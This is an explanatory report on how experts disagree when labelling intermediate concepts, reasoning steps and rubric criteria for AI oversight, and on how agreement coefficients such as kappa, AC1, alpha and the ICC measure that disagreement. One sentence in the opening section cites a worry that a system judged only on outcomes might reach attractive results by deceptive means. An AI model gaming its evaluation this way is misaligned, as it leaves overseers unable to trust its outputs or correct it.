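# Human oversight when expert annotators disagree about intermediate concepts

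## What experts are asked to judge besides the final answer

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces, correcting it, and supplying the judgements it learns from. In the simplest arrangement, the overseer checks only whether the final answer, such as a diagnosis or a sum, is right. Many methods also have experts judge the parts that make up an answer, such as a feature visible in a scan or a line in a proof. An expert's judgement on one of these parts is an intermediate label. These methods mostly assume that each part has one correct label, but qualified experts often label the same part differently, sometimes even when they agree about the answer.

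One reason to ask experts about intermediate concepts is to find out why a model answered as it did. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes models that accurately detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from magnified images. Clinicians hesitate to use these models because they cannot check how the models reach their predictions. If a model also reports the features it detects, such as streaks on the skin, the clinician can check whether the streaks are really there and whether they push the prediction in a sensible direction.

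Seeing the intermediate concepts behind a model's answer also lets experts correct it more precisely. If a doctor sees that the model has mistaken an artefact in an X-ray for a bone spur, they can correct that one concept and have the model recompute its answer, leaving the other concepts unchanged. If they saw only a doubtful answer, they could only accept or overrule it.

A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a school problem about a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, which makes the numerator 14. A solution that arrived at −14 and then lost the minus sign would also end at 14, and a grader who read only the last line would pass it. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call this "spurious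 reasoning". It matters most where people rely on the reasoning itself. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of a student who needs to see correct steps. They note that a program can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but that wrong solutions with right answers are much harder to catch. They also worry that, in the longer term, a system judged only on results might achieve attractive ones by deceptive means, and reasoning that people can follow would help to expose this.

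### Concepts, steps and criteria

A concept is a property that people can name and check, such as "irregular border" or "bone spur". The expert usually marks it present or absent, or rates it on a short scale. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, then computes its answer from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a radiologist who uses such a model to grade knee arthritis. She can check whether the model predicted that the joint space was too narrow, and see what grade it would predict if there were a bone spur. She makes an intervention when she changes a predicted concept and the model recomputes its answer. Skirzyński and colleagues also use the term "concept bottleneck model" for systems in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

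A step is one move in a line of reasoning. Step labels come mainly from mathematics, where language models write out their working before they answer. Giving feedback on every step is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous steps, such as those that were technically valid but poor suggestions. Uesato and colleagues instead asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect.

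A process reward model learns from labels like these to score the steps of new solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers also use the name for models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. That chance doesn't measure how good a step is, because a solver can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

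A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check the answers to much of what people ask language models. A medical question, for example, may have several good answers that differ in content and wording. For such tasks, developers have borrowed the rubric from education, where a marker assesses work against an explicit list of requirements, called criteria. Chen and colleagues explain that the most finely divided criteria require a yes-or-no judgment rather than a judgment of degree. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, each of which a response either satisfies or fails. One of their examples is that the response avoids misinformation. Experts may write the criteria, apply them, or both. Training requires verdicts on very many responses, so a language model, called a judge model, usually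 applies the rubric in a person's place.

Developers use these verdicts to train reward models, which score whole responses. They then use the scores to train another model or to choose among its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a language model to follow requests, collect people's preferences between responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. An ordinary reward model gives a score without reasons. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that first rates named attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and then combines the ratings into a score. A rubric also builds a score from separate judgments. According to *Rubric Rewards from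 Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), the common method is to add up the points for the criteria that a response satisfies.

### The assumption of one correct label

When a model learns from labels, the training program compares each prediction with the recorded label and counts the difference as the model's error. This difference measures error only if the recorded label is right, which requires that a right label exists.

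Much of the literature openly assumes that intermediate judgments have a correct answer. Koh and colleagues tie the validity of an intervention to how well the model's predicted concepts match the "true concepts". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an intervention as replacing a mispredicted concept with its "true value". For steps, *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that process supervision provides "the ground truth about each step". Gunjal and colleagues define each criterion by a function that returns one or zero for a given response, regardless of who is marking. Laguna and colleagues assume a single true reward function behind human preferences. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) observe that concept models typically treat the correcting human as an "oracle" who is always right and always confident, and whose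 verdict should override the model's.

For some parts, it is sound to assume that there is one correct judgment. If x/(3x − 7) equals 2/5, then 5x equals 2(3x − 7), and an annotator who marks that step incorrect has made a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, likewise think it may be reasonable to assume one shared truth when people label handwritten digits or everyday objects. But the same methods are also used for concepts such as "atypical" and criteria such as "explains clearly", whose wording leaves much to the expert's interpretation.

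Researchers tend to deal with this difficulty before training starts. Uesato and colleagues removed work from annotators who agreed too little with the others, and removed problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This is sensible if the aim is a clean test of a training method, but it leaves the data for which the assumption holds best. Lightman and colleagues let annotators label ambiguous steps as neutral, and postponed the decision about how to treat them until the model is used, when neutral steps can be counted as positive or negative.

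### Three dermatologists and one lesion

Suppose three dermatologists examine the same skin lesion under magnification. Two see an atypical pigment network and the third does not. All three advise a biopsy, which means removing tissue to examine in a laboratory.

A pigment network is a grid of brown or brown-black lines over a lighter brown background. According to *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma*, a typical network has lines of even colour and thickness that usually fade out at the edge, and it indicates a harmless mole. In an atypical network, the lines vary in colour and thickness, lie asymmetrically and may stop abruptly. This pattern suggests melanoma but occasionally appears in a Spitz nevus, a usually benign mole, so even if experts agreed that a network was atypical, they could not diagnose melanoma from that alone.

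The case is invented, but the task is common. In *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists from 14 European countries marked features, including atypical network, as present or absent. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, three experts with 20 years of experience reviewed images of melanomas, and agreement between two of them counted as concordance. Under that rule, the invented lesion would be recorded as "atypical network: present", and the third opinion would be omitted.

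If a developer trains a concept bottleneck model with that label, a prediction of "absent" counts as an error, although an experienced dermatologist would have said the same. The problem grows once the model is in the clinic. The model might report "present" and advise a biopsy when the third dermatologist is on duty. She also wants a biopsy, but for a different reason, perhaps irregular streaks or a change the patient had noticed. She corrects the concept to "absent", and the model recomputes its advice. If her reason is missing from the model's concepts or carries little weight there, the advice may well change from biopsy to watchful waiting, and her honest correction will have produced an answer she thinks is worse.

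Two of the three could have differed over the biopsy instead, or over both matters, or over neither. That makes four combinations.

| The network | The biopsy | What the dermatologists report |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | All three see an atypical network and advise a biopsy |
| Disagree | Agree | Two see it, one does not; all advise a biopsy |
| Agree | Disagree | All see it; two advise a biopsy, one advises waiting |
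| Disagree | Disagree | Two see it and advise a biopsy; one does not and advises waiting |

Full agreement among the three experts is the easiest case for an overseer, who can use the labels as they stand, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. All three may have misread the same poor image, or they may have chosen the same label for different reasons, one because the lines were thick and another because the pattern was lopsided. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) calls such differences in reasoning "within-label variation", and nobody can see them in the labels alone.

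When dermatologists disagree about a lesion's pigment network but agree on the biopsy, an overseer who checks only outcomes will miss the disagreement. That may be fine for the patient, but the disagreement matters when the concept label goes into a training set or when a doctor relies on the concept to correct the model.

If all the dermatologists see the pigment network but one would still wait, looking at it more carefully will not settle the disagreement. They disagree about what to do, for example about how high the risk of melanoma must be to justify a scar that may prove unnecessary. A concept bottleneck model maps a given set of concepts to one answer, so it cannot give both pieces of advice. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar split in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two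 annotators both reasoned that the first sentence failed to mention something, but one concluded "contradiction" and the other "neutral".

When experts disagree about both the network and the biopsy, the first dispute may explain the second. The overseer can check by asking the dissenter what she would advise if the network were atypical, the same question the radiologist put to her model. If her advice changes, settling the concept would settle the outcome. Otherwise the disputes are separate, and resolving one would not resolve the other.

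### Wrong labels and disputed labels

The overseer still cannot tell whether the third dermatologist made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counts a label as an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason. When annotators give different labels for valid reasons, researchers call the disagreement human label variation.

When two dermatologists label the network in a skin image atypical and a third does not, the third might have clicked the wrong box, in which case someone should correct her label. She might also find the image too blurred to judge, in which case the experts need a better image or the patient in person. Or she may see the same features as her colleagues but define "atypical" differently. *Improving Automatic Melanoma Diagnosis Using Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Irregular Networks* quotes two definitions from expert conferences.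 The older one requires a "network with irregular holes or thick lines", while the more recent one requires increased variability in the lines and an asymmetrical distribution. A network of evenly thick, symmetrically distributed lines therefore meets only the older definition. A better image would not resolve a disagreement of this kind, and a majority vote would treat her use of a different definition as a mistake.

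An expert who applies her own standard can still be wrong. Chew and colleagues distinguish a truth that all annotators share from a truth that belongs to each annotator, and an annotator can make errors under either. Under the second, a dermatologist errs when she overlooks a pigment network that she would call atypical by her own definition.

To apply the distinction, somebody has to ask annotators for their reasons and then judge them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label pairs of sentences and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. One pair combined the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the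 claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, while two of the other three accepted it. The label was an error under the study's rule, but most of the other annotators considered it legitimate, so the line between a wrong label and a disputed one depends on whom the overseer asks.

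## How agreement between experts is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two experts give the same label, called raw agreement or percent agreement. It suits any labels that either match or don't, but it also counts matches that happen by chance. Two annotators who marked almost every step of a solution "correct" without reading it would agree most of the time.

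Most agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, then divide by the largest value that the difference could take:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these coefficients, a value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which suits two experts who sort the same cases into categories. Its chance level depends on how often each expert used each category. For two categories, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* defines this level as the probability that both experts would say yes plus the probability that both would say no, if each labelled at random but kept their own proportions of yes and no.

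Suppose two experts label 100 reasoning steps as correct or incorrect and agree on 88. If each calls 90 steps correct, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each instead calls 50 steps correct, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

The drop from 0.76 to 0.33 reflects a real difference in the quality of the labels, even though raw agreement is 88% both times. When each expert marks 50 steps as incorrect, they agree on 44 of them, but when each marks 10, they agree on only 4. The second set of labels is much worse for a developer who wants to use them to find faulty steps.

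### The chance level is a choice

Kappa assumes that experts who were guessing would use each label as often as they actually did. Other coefficients use the same formula with a different assumption. An older one, S, assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the available categories, so with two labels, chance agreement is always 0.50. A newer one, Gwet's AC1, assumes less chance agreement the more unevenly the labels are used. The three coefficients differ widely for the two experts who each called 90 of 100 steps correct.

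| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value at 88% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

A published kappa can hide how chance agreement was set. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VPAC-Bench, a set of images of everyday activities labelled with the stage each activity has reached, for example whether a tool has touched the object yet. Two people labelled each of 120 examples, and their raw agreement averaged 86%. The team fixed chance agreement at 0.50, reasoning that annotators faced a two-way choice because they had picked each image for lying near a boundary between two stages. They reported the result, (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72, as Cohen's kappa.

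Assuming 50% chance agreement is defensible, but the resulting statistic is S rather than kappa. If the annotators had given one of the two labels to 80% of the images, the usual calculation would have put chance agreement at 0.68 and kappa at 0.56. The 86% agreement is an average over several kinds of label, including whether the person acting is visible. Dai and colleagues note that some of these labels were skewed, so a 50% baseline fits them poorly.

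The choice of agreement statistic can change which data look more consistent. Yazdani and colleagues collected three independent verdicts on each rubric criterion in a sample. Kappa was higher on medical prompts than on science prompts (0.88 versus 0.86), but AC1 was lower (0.90 versus 0.92).

Testing which coefficient comes closest to true reliability requires a task with known answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen and assembled their answers into 384 sessions of paired ratings. When they shifted the distribution of answers from an even split to 99 to 1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability, calculated from the known lengths, stayed at about 0.55. Across all the sessions, raw agreement predicted true reliability best,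 AC1 came second, and kappa tied for last.

This is strong evidence that a low kappa does not prove experts were careless. It is weaker evidence for dropping kappa, because mistakes about different bars matter equally, whereas faulty steps and dangerous features are often both rare and important. When labels are lopsided, a low kappa can be a sign that experts are not finding the same steps or features. It is safest to publish the full table of who labelled what, so that readers can calculate any of these coefficients.

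### More experts, graded scales and strictness

Cohen's kappa compares two experts and, in its basic form, counts every mismatch alike. Many projects have more annotators than that, gaps in the data, and ratings on a scale, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, describes a coefficient for all these situations:

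alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two labels for the same case. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of case. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. Any mismatch between categories counts as 1, while the difference between numerical ratings is usually the squared distance. In Krippendorff's example, four observers label twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 labels missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as quantities, because several of the mismatched labels were close in value. With two experts and two categories, alpha almost equals kappa, and it is 0.34 for the lopsided labels above.

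The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings only. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + unwanted variance)

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare three versions of the intraclass correlation, which differ in what they count as unwanted variation. The "absolute agreement" version counts differences in strictness between experts, and the "consistency" version leaves them out. The oldest, one-way version assumes that no such differences exist. Consistency is enough if the ratings will only be used to rank responses. If a response has to score at least 4 to pass, strictness matters, so absolute agreement is the relevant version.

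The coefficients can differ widely on the same ratings. For example, a strict expert might rate four responses 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 5, while a lenient one rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The experts rank the responses identically and always differ by two points, so the consistency ICC is 1.00, but the absolute agreement ICC is only 0.25. Alpha, calculated with squared distances, is −0.17, which seems to mean that the experts agree less than they would by chance.

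Alpha is negative because the two ratings of each response differ more, on average, than two ratings drawn from the pool of eight. The two ratings of a response always come from different experts, so they always differ by 2, and the observed disagreement is the square of that, 4. Two ratings drawn from the pool sometimes come from the same expert, and those pairs contain no difference in strictness. The average squared distance in the pool is therefore only 3.43, and alpha is 1 − 4 / 3.43.

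*krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) shows that alpha with squared distances is in effect the one-way ICC, which has no term for each expert's strictness. Liljequist and colleagues show that this version is negative when the variance between experts, divided by the number of experts, exceeds the variance between cases. They recommend calculating all three versions of the ICC, since a consistency ICC well above the absolute agreement ICC is a sign that the experts differ in strictness.

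A negative alpha does not show that experts ranked responses in opposite orders, because a large gap between their average ratings lowers alpha even when their rankings match. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of −0.20 for one criterion with such a gap, where two psychiatrists' average ratings differed by 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

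### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A single coefficient shows how much experts disagree, but not what kinds of disagreement are involved. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein name several kinds of "noise", by which they mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. Level noise is a difference in general strictness, like that between a tough judge and a lenient one. Pattern noise is a difference in how experts react to particular cases. It can arise because experts value different qualities in the work, as *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) suggests for reviewers of research. Occasion noise is variation within one person. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, also titled *Noise*, gives the example of a judge who is tired and hurried on some days and rested and attentive on others.

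*Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the book's formula for combining these parts, in which the square of total noise (system noise) equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise. In this formula, occasion noise is part of pattern noise, but many researchers list it separately, as this report does below.

Researchers have several experts judge the same cases and then divide the variance in their judgments into its parts. In this invented example, three experts rate one response from 1 to 10 on three criteria.

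| Criterion | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Completeness | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The overall average rating is 5. Ratings for accuracy average 2 points above this, and Expert A's ratings average 1 point above it, so A's expected rating for accuracy is 8. A gave it 9, and the extra point is the remainder for that cell. The squared distances from 5 across the whole table add up to 36, of which 24 come from the criteria, 6 from the experts and 6 from the remainders.

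Dividing the sums for criteria, experts and the remainder by their degrees of freedom (2, 2 and 4) gives 12, 3 and 1.5. The first two overstate the variance from criteria and experts, because the remainders also spread the averages by chance. Subtracting 1.5 from each and dividing by 3, the number of ratings behind each average, gives variances of 3.5 for criteria and 0.5 for experts. The remainder's variance is 1.5. Criteria therefore account for 64% of the total variance, experts for 9% and the remainder for 27%. The expert share is level noise, but the criterion share isn't disagreement, since every expert may find a response accurate but unclear.

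Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, apply this method to doctors' verdicts on whether AI-written medical answers meet rubric criteria, and attribute only 2.4% of the variance to the individual doctor. They interpret the remainder as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This goes somewhat too far, because their model has terms for the doctor and the criterion but none for the particular answer. The remainder therefore also includes differences in quality between answers, about which the doctors may agree.

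Even in the small table, where everyone rated the same response, nobody can tell whether A gave an extra point for accuracy because she always rewards it more than her colleagues do (pattern noise) or because she was in a generous mood (occasion noise). Liljequist and colleagues show that with one rating per cell, the two merge into a single term. Recruiting more experts doesn't separate the two kinds of noise, because each expert still rates each case only once.

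Estimating occasion noise requires the same expert to rate the same case twice, preferably far enough apart that she has forgotten her first rating. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. If every repeat in the table differed from the original by one point, occasion noise would account for 0.5 of the remainder's variance of 1.5, and stable pattern noise for the other 1.0.

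Repeat scoring costs less with judge models than with doctors. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), three judge models each scored every response in a sample three times. Differences between the responses accounted for 67% of the variance in scores, and noise accounted for the rest. Of that noise, 46% came from the same judge scoring the same response differently, and about half came from differences between judges. Taking the consensus of three scores from one judge is a common precaution, but it does not reduce the noise that comes from differences between judges.

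Ratings repeated close together can miss part of the occasion noise. When a judge model graded identical slide decks twice in *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), scores given in the same session seemed to shift up or down together. An expert who repeats her ratings within one afternoon may likewise be in the same mood both times.

The split helps an overseer decide what to do next. If an expert changes her verdict on an unchanged case, she probably made a mistake or found the case borderline, and a second look or an average of her verdicts will help. If she consistently differs from her colleagues, she may be applying a different standard or repeatedly overlooking something, and an overseer cannot tell which from the variances.

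### What the customary cut-offs are worth

Researchers usually translate a coefficient into a word. On Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Cicchetti's scale for the ICC starts "good" at 0.60 and "excellent" at 0.75. Krippendorff is stricter about alpha. He wants 0.80 and advises against relying on data below 0.67. A value of 0.65 is therefore substantial, good or inadequate, depending on the scale. Although the scales are for different coefficients, kappa and alpha are nearly equal for two experts and two categories, so the same labels could show substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and be too unreliable to use on Krippendorff's.

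Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, and the examples above give little reason to trust any fixed bands. The rating for the two experts who agreed on 88 steps changes from "fair" to "substantial" when only the balance of their labels changes. The ICC similarly depends on the choice of cases. With the variances from the small table, the absolute agreement ICC is 3.5 / 5.5 = 0.64, which is "good". If the variance between criteria were half as large, with the same noise, the ICC would be 1.75 / 3.75 = 0.47, which is "fair".

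Agreement estimates from small samples are also imprecise. Hughes reanalyses Krippendorff's twelve items and shows that removing a single one, on which the four observers gave four different labels, raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86, past the 0.80 threshold. The repeated grades in *Better Deck or Different Judge?* had ICCs of 0.77 and 0.78, which are "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale, but the lower ends of their intervals were 0.31 and 0.44, which are "poor" and "fair". Hughes concludes that the required level of agreement should depend on the use, as do Liljequist and colleagues. More noise is acceptable in labels that only need to rank a thousand responses correctly on average than in a label that decides whether one patient has a biopsy.

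Meeting a cut-off for agreement, however strict, does not prove that experts are correct. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* reports Kahneman and colleagues' view that noise is a sign of error, but its absence does not rule error out. Experts who all err in the same direction produce no noise. In the hardest condition of the bar experiment, where the lengths differed by one pixel, raters agreed in 52% of pairs. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, they agreed on a wrong answer in 19% of all pairs, so more than a third of their agreements were wrong.

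When a label depends on a definition, perfect agreement may show only that the experts use the same definition. For example, two panels of dermatologists could each reach an alpha of 1.00 and still give the same lesion opposite labels, because one panel was trained on the older definition of an atypical network and the other on the newer one.

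## How far experts agree on concepts, criteria and reasoning steps

Researchers have measured how far observers agree on atypical pigment network, a feature of the invented skin lesion. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) reports a value of 0.42 for this feature, using Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. The five observers, working blind, marked features in 200 magnified images of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas. One observer had more than ten years' experience with such images, two had more than five and two had less.

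With a kappa of 0.42, three dermatologists would often split two to one. If half of all the observers' labels were "present", two observers would disagree on 29% of lesions. Three observers either all agree or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three pairs disagree. Three observers would therefore split on 29% × 3/2, or about 44%, of lesions. If only 20% of the labels were "present", they would still split on 28%.

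Of the study's 22 kappas, 17 lay between 0.30 and 0.50. These are some of them:

| Feature | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 |
| Asymmetry of structure (yes or no) | 0.49 |
| Three or more colours | 0.46 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 |
| Irregular globules | 0.38 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 |
| Milky red areas | 0.30 |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 |

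The study doesn't report how often the observers marked each feature, so the lowest values are hard to interpret. Structureless brown areas may have been rare, or the observers may have disagreed about what counts as one. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues note that blue-black pigmentation has a good written definition but think agreement on it may still be too low for clinical use. They recommend that basic checklists for non-experts include only structures that most dermatologists can easily identify.

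Other experts have agreed much better. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians* (Mun, Ohn and colleagues, 2016), two experienced dermatologists marked 12 features in 122 lesions, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. The lowest kappa was about as high as the highest in the Spanish study. For brown structureless areas at the edge of the lesion, kappa was at least 0.55, compared with 0.05 for a similar feature in the Spanish study.

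The choice of lesions probably explains much of the gap. In the Korean study, 63 of the 100 harmless moles looked so typical that nobody had biopsied them, and 19 of the 22 melanomas were already invasive. Mun and colleagues also excluded patients with poor photographs. The Spanish team included only lesions that a laboratory had examined, and doctors mostly send a lesion to a laboratory when it looks doubtful. The two studies also differed in the number of observers and their experience, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. To judge how reliable a concept label is, a developer needs an agreement figure from cases like those the model will be used on.

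Marking a feature as present is also a different task from choosing the features that matter. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, drew up a fixed list, or ontology, of melanoma and mole features. They asked clinicians to diagnose images and pick the features that explained each diagnosis. They compared pairs of clinicians using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total number both picked. For example, if each clinician picks two features and they share one, the score is 0.5. The average over 5,165 pairs was 0.28.

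This figure understates how far the clinicians agreed about what was visible, because a clinician who left a feature out may have seen it and thought it unimportant. Each feature on the list is also tied to one diagnosis, so clinicians who disagreed about whether a lesion was a melanoma or a mole would share few features, if any. Such disagreements must have been common, since the clinicians' average accuracy without help was only 66%. They are unlikely to fully explain the figure, though, because even when a clinician and the study's AI system both diagnosed melanoma, their features overlapped by only 0.46.

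The AI system learned from labels by 14 dermatologists, who knew each lesion's diagnosis before labelling it. At least two of them labelled each lesion, and Chanda and colleagues recorded every feature that any of them chose. One dermatologist explained most of the moles with the label "melanoma simulator". The system learned to give the same explanation for moles, and many of the clinicians who later tested it disagreed with that explanation.

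### Lung nodules

Radiologists have rated lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans, on finer scales. Four radiologists looked for nodules on each of the 1,018 scans in the LIDC-IDRI collection. They rated nodules of at least 3 mm for characteristics such as spiculation (spikes at the edge), lobulation (a scalloped outline) and margin (how sharply the edge is defined). In *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2018) explain that a nodule may have one to four sets of ratings, because not all four radiologists annotated every nodule.

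Shen and colleagues used the collection to train a model that predicts such characteristics along with the likelihood of cancer. They left out spiculation and lobulation because the archive that hosts the scans had reported inconsistent ratings of both in an unknown subset of cases. The ratings may be inconsistent because some radiologists read the scale backwards. A spiculation rating of 1 means marked spikes and 5 means none, whereas a malignancy rating of 5 is the most worrying. If that is what happened, the inconsistency is an error and not a difference of opinion, but nobody can correct it without knowing which cases it affected.

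They also left out internal structure, which the radiologists nearly always rated as soft tissue. Raw agreement on this label would be very high, but the label would hardly help tell one nodule from another.

For margin, Shen and colleagues averaged each nodule's ratings and recorded an average of 4 or more as "sharp". Ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 5 would therefore become "sharp", and the training label would not show that one radiologist had doubts. The collection doesn't include confirmed diagnoses, so the final label that the model learned to predict, malignant or benign, also came from averaging the radiologists' opinions.

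### Rubric criteria and criticisms

Doctors who apply the same written criterion to the same answer still differ fairly often. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians graded answers from 11 language models to 250 medical cases. For each answer, they marked the case's 30 criteria as met or not met, so each group made 82,500 decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, who are still training in their specialty. The second had 45, nearly all more senior.

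The study reports agreement as macro-F1. For the label "met", F1 is again the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of criteria both groups marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks from the two groups. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding figure for "not met". Macro-F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the 11 models, with a mean of 0.77.

Macro-F1 does not correct for chance agreement. One group marked 51% of the criteria as met and the other 54%, so two groups marking at random in those proportions would have scored about 0.50. At those proportions, a macro-F1 of 0.77 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of roughly 0.54.

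The physicians agreed most on DeepSeek V3.2's answers and least on Kimi K2.5's. According to *ClinConsensus*, the answers they disagreed on were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. Each grader had to decide whether an implied point counted as met.

That is a reasonable explanation, but the number of graders may also have contributed. In the second group, between 21 and 31 physicians graded the answers of each of the four models with the highest agreement, while only 4 to 12 graded those of each of the other seven. With so few graders, one or two unusually strict or lenient physicians could have lowered the figure.

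An automated grader can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, so a high score for the grader doesn't prove that the experts agree. The same team trained a small judge model on physicians' verdicts. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 against the first group of physicians and 0.81 against the second, while the macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.77. A model that has learned what a typical physician would decide can be closer to both groups than they are to each other.

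Even if two doctors agree that an answer meets a criterion, they may disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. For 285 of the cases, physicians from leading hospitals wrote their own answers, and other physicians graded them against the rubrics. On average, the answers met only 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians who wrote them may have been brief or left out what seemed obvious, or they may have had a different idea of what a good answer needs.

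Scientists face a similar task when they assess a peer review, a colleague's critique of a research paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms, some written by human reviewers and some by AI systems. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it had enough evidence. For 27 papers, two scientists independently rated the same 908 criticisms. They received written guidelines but no training session.

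| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? (yes or no) | 908 | 86% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Is it significant? (three levels) | 743 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? (yes or no) | 583 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The study relies mainly on AC1 because the answers to the two yes-or-no questions were very lopsided, and it describes agreement on both as almost perfect. The underlying counts are less encouraging. Both scientists judged 743 criticisms correct, and these went on to the second question. Raw agreement was 85.8%, or 779 criticisms, so they agreed that 36 were incorrect and disagreed on the other 129. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other accepted it about two times in three.

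The scientists agreed even less about which of the human reviewers' criticisms were wrong. At least one scientist rejected 98 of them, but both rejected only 11. For AI systems' criticisms, the figures were 67 and 25. Raw agreement was similar for both sources, at 85% and 88%.

Some of the disagreements may come from the guidelines, which required scientists to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had "any slight doubt". People differ in how much doubt they count as slight. On whether the evidence was sufficient, the two scientists disagreed over 70 criticisms and agreed that it was insufficient for fewer than ten.

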